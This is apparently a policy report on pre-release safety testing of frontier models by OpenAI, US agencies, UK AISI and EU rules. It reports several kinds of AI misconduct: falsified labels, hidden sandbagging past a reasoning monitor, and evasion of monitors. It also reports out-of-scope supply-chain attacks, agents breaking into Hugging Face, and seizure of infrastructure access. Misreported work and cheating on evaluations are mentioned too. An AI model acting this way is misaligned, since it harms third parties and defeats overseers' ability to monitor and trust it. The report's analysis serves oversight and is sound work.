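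The comparison with Fable 5 is more troubling. Before Fable 5's launch, UK AISI had found a jailbreak that worked on single requests but only partly on longer tasks. For Sol, it found universal jailbreaks that worked on long tasks. Yet the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and the administration raised no public objection to Sol's general release. There may have been a good reason to treat the two models differently, since OpenAI had tried to block the reported attacks before launch and UK AISI's testers could see more of its safeguards. But without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether the difference was justified.

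The lack of criteria also makes it harder to rule out other motives. On the day of general release, Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. There is no evidence that these discussions affected the review. But a government that may become a part-owner of a company has an interest in its launches, and written criteria would make the government's decisions easier to trust.

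The request had no public deadline, so OpenAI could promise customers only that the models would arrive "in the coming weeks". The request also gave companies no formal act to appeal, whereas an Anthropic customer could sue over the export order. If officials had asked OpenAI to leave a company off the list, that company might never have found out, and if it had, the White House could have said the choice was OpenAI's.

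In the administration's defence, the framework was not due until August 1, so officials had no finished rules to apply. The request to OpenAI was also much milder than the order Anthropic received. These points justify an interim arrangement, but officials could still have sent OpenAI a short letter listing their concerns, the tests they wanted and a decision date. On July 8, as general release approached, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* noted that binding release standards still did not exist.

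Officials knew of OpenAI's plans before June 26, but how long before is not public. Four private testing organisations had access for 23 days before the limited release and 36 days before general release. They and UK AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning. How long CAISI had access and what it could see are not public. The government's request delayed general release, although the government had no formal power over the date. No published finding is known to have delayed it.

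## GPT-6 Astra and its successors: a company delays its own releases

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. The company chose to slow this release because its own tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Later that month it canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and on November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI judged all three models by its own standards, and the extra time did not necessarily go to outside testers.

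### From the August warning to the September release

On the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

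OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company therefore stopped some work under a written policy before anyone was sure that the model was dangerous.

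In July, agents running on two models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the delay affected those more than the September release.

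Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, the first it had given any model. OpenAI's most direct evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

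Two days later, OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations, including participants in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it within days, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the free plan and the cheapest paid plan were excluded. A few days gives the first customers too little time to find many problems that could delay the wider release.

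The limits on what customers could do with Astra were more substantial. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the permissions that OpenAI gives approved defenders. Google also restricted the initial release of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30. As with GPT-5.6, such limits do not by themselves give outside reviewers more time.

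### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. It gives the length of testing for only one outside group, Apollo Research, which had three days.

| Tester | What it could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
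| SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoints, including a helpful-only one, and two versions with safeguards | Not public | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse |
| Irregular | Version not stated | Not public | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware |
| Gray Swan | Checkpoint with safeguards | Not public | 8.5% success for hidden malicious instructions, given 15 attempts |
| Four private testing organisations | Testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Not public | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
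| UK AISI | Version not stated, with raw reasoning | Not public | Serious out-of-scope attacks in simulations, some tests unfinished |
| US government | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Apollo's result looks like a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the same task. But Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend), because Apollo had so little time and because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in about half of Apollo's samples.

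OpenAI still listed among the card's main points that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more data than Apollo. When it simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. However, Astra suspected a test more often than Sol in this simulation too. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

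More time would have let Apollo build tests that were harder to recognise, but time alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Outside testers with a few days and no view of the model's internals would be even less likely to catch it.

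Irregular's tests show that a safety rating can depend heavily on the choice of test. Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On these results alone, OpenAI could have argued for the lower High rating. The long tests by OpenAI's own experts gave it better grounds for Critical. The browser test took 41 hours to run, so a team with three days could not have run it twice in a row.

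The model also had a better refusal figure than Sol in SecureBio's tests, although the best models SecureBio had tested earlier did better still. UK AISI wrote that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis of whether people could monitor the model. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

All these groups had given OpenAI at least some results before the release, and the public first saw those results in OpenAI's summary on launch day. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal Safeguards Report, and the card includes only a public summary of that report. OpenAI reasonably left out details that could help attackers, but readers can't tell how much the outside findings influenced the decision.

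### How long the US government had

According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, Sam Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. The length of the government's testing is not public. The main text of the system card has no section on tests by CAISI or any other US agency.

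The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows could have begun on August 4 at the earliest. On August 7, OpenAI still described government testing of Astra as a future step. If the review began after that announcement, it lasted less than four weeks, and possibly only a few days. CAISI could have started earlier under its separate agreement with OpenAI, but there is no public sign that it did.

Outsiders can't conclude much from officials asking for no changes. The officials may have tested the safeguards thoroughly and found them good. They may also have run out of time, or measured only Astra's hacking ability, which is what the order's classified tests are for. Altman's statement is consistent with each of these explanations.

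The other testers' schedules are almost as hard to reconstruct. Anyone who started on August 7 had 19 weekdays before the first customers got the model, one fewer than the European code of practice treats as appropriate. Some may have started earlier on older checkpoints. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards, while Apollo got three days with a near-final version. That short window may be justified, since a near-final version probably did not exist until much of the safeguard work was done. Even so, OpenAI could have set a later release date to allow two more weeks of outside testing at the end.

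### GPT-6.1 Astra: the release OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September it said it was holding the model back. Bloomberg (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

According to every public account, OpenAI made the judgement itself. No outside test of GPT-6.1 Astra is publicly known, and no official is known to have asked for the delay. OpenAI has not published the model's test results or the score it would have needed to pass. The company delayed only the strongest model in the 6.1 generation and released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

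GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in the Astra line of a safety concern changing a release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its best product while competing closely with Anthropic. For GPT-6 Astra, the company had said only that it delayed "parts" of development and release, and without an original date, nobody outside the company can calculate how long that delay was.

OpenAI's reason in August was the Critical rating, which concerned what Astra could do, whereas it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how the model tended to behave. In its August 18 post, OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that its approach had to go beyond the current framework. The September decision seems to reflect this stricter approach, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders can't predict when it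 would hold back another model for the same reason.

The company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for the delay. A model that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and business customers would soon notice. The delay was therefore less of a sacrifice, but that doesn't mean the safety concern was insincere.

The timing of new versions is also a problem for outside reviewers. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-6.1 already existed and claimed that most of its training could take place within a week. If that is roughly right, a 20-business-day review takes several times as long as training the new version. Companies would then have to wait for reviewers after every update or decide which updates are large enough to need a full review.

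### GPT-6.2 Astra: what had changed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on Tuesday, November 17, about seven weeks after announcing the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reports that in the meantime OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* focuses on better professional work at a lower price. Most of the evidence on safety comes from the system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

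After finding that the new models were easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group.

OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to customers. It also kept the Critical rating for cybersecurity.

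On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI may have decided that the remaining fault was minor. Without results for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check whether the new model met the standard that the old one had missed.

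In September, OpenAI wrote that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that it would not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not publish the limit. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Presumably OpenAI judged that the model was within the limit or that other evidence made up for the change, but the published material doesn't show which.

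UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research contributed outside evaluations. The time each had and the version each tested are not public. OpenAI reported their results in its system card, and they did not all agree with the company's or with one another. OpenAI's general biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements. UK AISI placed the model among the strongest at hacking, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

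thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and did less well on purpose. That is one possible explanation, but the groups also used different tasks, which may be enough to account for the gap. A longer review could have helped to settle the matter, for example by having Sequitur and OpenAI run each other's tests on the same version. It is not public whether they tried this before November 17.

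### Harm before the release date

All these tests aimed to find problems before customers got a model. The July intrusion at Hugging Face happened earlier in the process, while OpenAI was running a test with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Agents working on these tasks attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Yeni Şafak reports that roughly 700 agents took part.

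A longer review before release could not have prevented this, because the harm came from models that were still being tested. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have stopped the attack, but they did not protect Hugging Face from the test. OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on employees' use of its models and on its largest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

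In a separate incident, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers did not have that version either.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and only a restricted group may use it at first. Automated monitors cover all of Astra's tool use, including during training. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when the monitors detect something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors detect a problem, which is a long time for a model that can attack computer networks.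 Outsiders had no known part in these early checks until November, when OpenAI let in embedded assessors.

An outside review tied to a release date also misses any model that the company never releases, and those may be the models that worry its developers most. Exame (2026), relaying an Axios report of November 24, says employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some of their newest models might never reach the public because they were so hard to control. The companies could still use such models for their own research.

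The release date still matters for other dangers, such as criminal misuse. Before release, a criminal can get help from a model only if someone steals it or gives him access, but a general release lets millions of people try. Reviewers therefore need time to test the finished safeguards before release, and some information about what happens during training and internal use.

Earlier outside testing also has to be secure. ExploitGym was itself a safety test, and outside evaluators run similar ones, often with the safeguards switched off. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its outside testers for high-risk work. Irregular reported testing Astra without access to the public internet. Such precautions take time to set up, and testers who can't start on them until the model arrives lose part of an already short access window.

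### Why OpenAI's delays are only partial evidence

The delays are good evidence that a company's internal checks can change its plans, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have done something less expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

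But OpenAI made these decisions in unusual circumstances. Its agents had just attacked another company, and the state of Alabama had opened an investigation into the breach. By the time of the September decision, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported further security incidents. The events of 2026 can't show whether OpenAI would act the same way in a quieter year, when a delay would attract less praise and a launch less criticism.

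OpenAI's leaders, who stood to gain from a launch, decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready and that GPT-6.2 Astra was. Both judgements may have been right. Outsiders could have checked them much more easily if OpenAI had published both models' scores on the same tests of whether they stayed within scope and reported honestly, along with the scores it required for release. Most of these figures would be of little use to an attacker.

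OpenAI announced 27 days before GPT-6 Astra's first release that outside bodies would test it, but how much notice each tester had of the date is not public. Apollo had a near-final version for three days. How long the other testers and the US government had is not public, and neither is what US officials saw. Different testers had access to the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version or its safeguards' decisions. No outside test of GPT-6.1 Astra is known, and the testing periods for GPT-6.2 Astra are not public. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement, and no outside finding is known to have changed any of the three release dates.

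## The UK AI Security Institute: access after the United States

UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before their general release, each time with the developer's agreement. In September 2026 this access came to depend on the US government as well. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, and it reportedly dropped the request in October.

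### What the institute can ask for

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and agreed to give the British government early access to their latest models, according to *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании* (2025), published on the Russian site ПульсХаб. The government set up the institute that November. Its staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether developers could lose control of them. *ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year.

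AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30. When an MP asked in April 2026 about making independent safety assessments compulsory for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that the institute's role was to build up evidence and inform government decisions. UK AISI can therefore report its findings to the developer and British ministers, but it can't demand a model, delay a launch or make a company fix a fault.

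The government doesn't say which models the institute has received. In January 2026, when an MP asked about the latest models from four companies, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. If the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it never received the model, found nothing worth reporting or was not free to publish.

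### Test results and release dates

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by April 20, judging by its place in the institute's list of posts. The evaluation gives no start date for the testing. The model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours.

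Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The samples are too small to show how much of the gain was real, but the newer version did better on both. A report on an early version can therefore understate the capabilities users eventually get, even if the institute tests and publishes quickly.

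OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-5.5 before release, and the institute published its report between April 28 and May 5. The model passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so the two models are too close to rank.

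Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) accepted that OpenAI's updated safeguards might hold, but argued that testing before release achieves little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to act on their findings. Companies have no such obligation for any test UK AISI does. Testers can't verify safety partly because they lack time, especially when safeguards change just before a launch.

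The gap between access and publication is clearest for GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested the model before release but published its report on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing it on September 3. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson telling ITPro that the institute had tested Astra "only last week". Taken literally, this puts at least some of the testing in the last week or two before the launch. OpenAI already had the main finding when it released the model.

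That finding was about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. The institute gave Astra a security task inside a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block such behaviour. Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally after the institute clarified the limits in its instructions. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

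This result was a good reason to require monitoring wherever Astra could use tools, and OpenAI added it for its customers. It was not necessarily a reason to stop the release. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, and the institute warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But a business deciding in early September whether to let Astra work on its code had to wait more than three weeks for the institute's own account.

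OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and UK AISI published its findings two weeks later, on December 1. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* that OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

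These numbers are much firmer than April's, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 76% under the test conditions. But those conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no security staff responding to the attack, and a router fault that gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

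GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, about as long as OpenAI's own browser test of the model, so a team with only a few days would have almost no time to correct a faulty set-up and start again. Test preparation also goes out of date quickly. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for several months, but its director, Henry de Zoete, said the models beat it on the first attempt.

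### The September request

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The accounts describe a request and mention no order or legal penalty. In an August letter, senators had asked the administration which legal authorities it would use to limit foreign access to models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

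A senior US official explained the request by saying that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of a change in policy, or with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. The official and Bloomberg could both be right if American agencies had already been testing first but had usually finished early enough to leave UK AISI some time.

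Claude Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is confirmed to have missed. Anthropic withheld it from the institute earlier in September, saying that the model was available only to a group of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, and the institute could still test it. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that nobody has explained the difference.

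The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects them to the request, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them from the institute.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which relays Politico's article, the companies had to choose between shutting out the institute and annoying the White House.

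Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the British government played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. De Zoete had already acknowledged the missing Anthropic model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he wrote that the institute's relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That may be true of the range as a whole, but tests of other models provide little information about Mythos 5.1.

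On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg pressed him on how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

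UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that, since the reversal, it has had access to at least one major OpenAI model before release. There is no public evidence that it has had the same access to a new Anthropic model. Neither government has published terms for this access, so it isn't clear whether American agencies still get models first or how long UK AISI may have to wait.

### Testing in sequence and in parallel

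The order of testing matters most when the release date is fixed. In a hypothetical example, a company finishes a model on May 3, 2027 and plans to release it on May 24, which leaves 21 days for testing. An American agency needs 14 days for its tests and UK AISI needs 10.

If the Americans go first and start on time, UK AISI gets the last seven days before release, three fewer than it needs. But the Americans spend four days setting up a secure system and start on May 7, which leaves UK AISI three days. The Americans then find a possible attack and take three more days to confirm it. They finish on May 23, and UK AISI gets the model on the same day as the public.

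The second reviewer's window is whatever remains after the first reviewer's delays and tests, here 21 − 4 − 17 = 0 days. Each extra day for the first reviewer costs the second a day, and the first has no reason to hurry. With the same American delays, other arrangements would give these results:

| Arrangement | American agency | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, release on May 24 | 17 days | 0 days |
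| In parallel from May 3 | 17 days | 21 days |
| UK AISI starts on May 8, whatever happens | 17 days | 16 days |
| In sequence, release postponed to June 3 | 17 days | 10 days |

Late changes to the model also cause fewer problems when the teams test in parallel. If the company replaced the model on May 14, both teams would have ten days with the new version. If they tested in sequence, the Americans would have to repeat some of their tests, leaving the British less time.

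Parallel testing burdens the company, which has to support two teams at once and protect an unreleased model in two places. American agencies would also lose their head start, which was the point of the request. Starting UK AISI on a fixed date is a reasonable compromise because it gives American agencies a first look without letting their delays use up all the testing time. In the example, they would spend four days of their five-day head start on setup, which would give them a good reason to prepare earlier next time.

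### The American case for going first

The best argument for the request, as for giving trusted partners early access, is that whoever has the model first gains time to repair flaws before an attacker can use the model. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos. American agencies could do the same for government networks before anyone abroad has the model. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* similarly defended early government access under the June executive order as a way to protect the public, the economy and critical infrastructure.

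Every additional tester also adds some risk of a leak or an accident. UK AISI found that agents had acted outside the limits of the test 19 times, in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the institute had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but had not explicitly told them how they were allowed to use it. The institute has since tightened its security, and it ran the Zero Energy tests offline.

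This supports strict rules for any tester more than it supports excluding the British, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had also led to break-ins. The argument about repairs is stronger, but it leaves unclear when the head start should end. The US official wanted American systems to be secure before allies got the models, and repairs can take much longer than tests. By the time the repairs were finished, ordinary customers in Britain might already be using the model with its safeguards, while the institute was still waiting to examine it without them.

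### The case for a second government

A second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. The router fault in Zero Energy affected every run in the same way, so more runs in the same environment would not have shown how much it mattered. Another agency's simulation probably would not have had the same fault. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Two teams that build their own tasks and read their own transcripts are less likely to both miss the same kind of cheating.

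Publication is another reason for UK AISI to have access. The investment site Value The Markets reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI on national security grounds to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If that is right, UK AISI is the main government source of public test results on American models, and the office that gave CAISI this instruction also asked companies to keep models from UK AISI. The British government also has no part in American decisions about which companies to favour, although its ministers have their own interest in good relations with Washington and the developers.

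The UK and US governments jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Joint work saves time, but a flaw in a shared task can affect both governments' results, so each would still need some tests of its own.

Britain has no obvious alternative to voluntary access. A University of Surrey white paper urges governments to consider sovereign control of powerful AI, but acknowledges that competing directly with the United States and China is nearly impossible. UK AISI will therefore keep depending on American companies for access to models and on the US government not to object.

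There is no public information on how much notice UK AISI had of the 2026 releases, or on how long it had access to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. It did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Its testers used versions of both Astra models with safeguards switched off, and could read GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning. The institute had no power over any release date, and there is no public sign that its findings changed one.

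## European and US state law: what is due before release

UK AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand access, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have also written duties for frontier developers. Most of these require a company to document or publish something by the day of release. Few give an authority any time before then, and none makes a company wait for approval.

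### Notifying the Commission

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations).

Article 52 of the Act (European Commission's online text) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. Developers usually learn this early, because training a large model "takes considerable planning", including the allocation of computing power (Commission guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that a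 developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before customers do, which is the earliest notice an authority gets under any of these laws. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the condition, and Article 52 does not require a release date, test results or access to the model. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the model keeps its classification and the resulting duties, but the developer can still release it.

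Notifications may also become less informative as more models pass the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

### The framework and the model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more precise deadlines. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, but those that do not sign must still obey the Act. The news site Arab48 (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

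The code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires two main documents. The first is a safety framework, which the company must approve no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The company then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that notifies late could therefore deliver its framework only a week before release. The framework must estimate when the company expects to exceed the highest risk level its models have reached, which gives officials rough advance notice, but it need not include any results for the new model.

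Those results go into the second document, the Model Report. The company must use it to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also include all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports by these evaluators. The AI Office would learn much more from this than the public learns from a typical system card.

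The company has to write the report before release, but it only has to give the AI Office access "by the time they place a model on the market", so sending it on the morning of the launch would be enough. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report gives the company's reasons for going ahead and describes any major changes in the wider risks, but it can leave out the detailed test results. Officials might therefore first read those results three weeks after customers received the model.

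"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model in the EU in the course of business, so even a limited release to European customers could make the report due. A release limited to American organisations, such as that of Claude Mythos 5.1, presumably would not.

If a company deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its earlier justification, the code also requires it to complete a new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, which may again be after release.

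### When outside evaluators are required

The company frameworks of 2025 largely let companies decide whether to involve outside testers. With two exceptions, the code requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, as part of an assessment that must be finished before release.

The company does not need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through the process or was on the market before the code. To qualify, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A new flagship will rarely qualify, since companies build flagships to be more capable.

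But the company makes the comparison itself, separately for each risk, and the result may depend on which tests it uses. OpenAI might have qualified for the exception for biology with GPT-6.2 Astra based on its own results, but it would have been very unlikely to qualify based on Sequitur's, which showed large improvements. The question did not arise in practice because outside groups tested the model anyway.

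The other exception applies if a company cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and notified suitable candidates promptly. It can then go ahead without them but has to treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty. This sensibly prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. A company could abuse the exception by offering evaluators too little time, but that would arguably not count as a proper search, because the code entitles evaluators to adequate time.

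### What the 20 business days mean

The code's appendix on resources for evaluation teams requires that they have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Another provision gives independent external evaluators the same right to adequate time.

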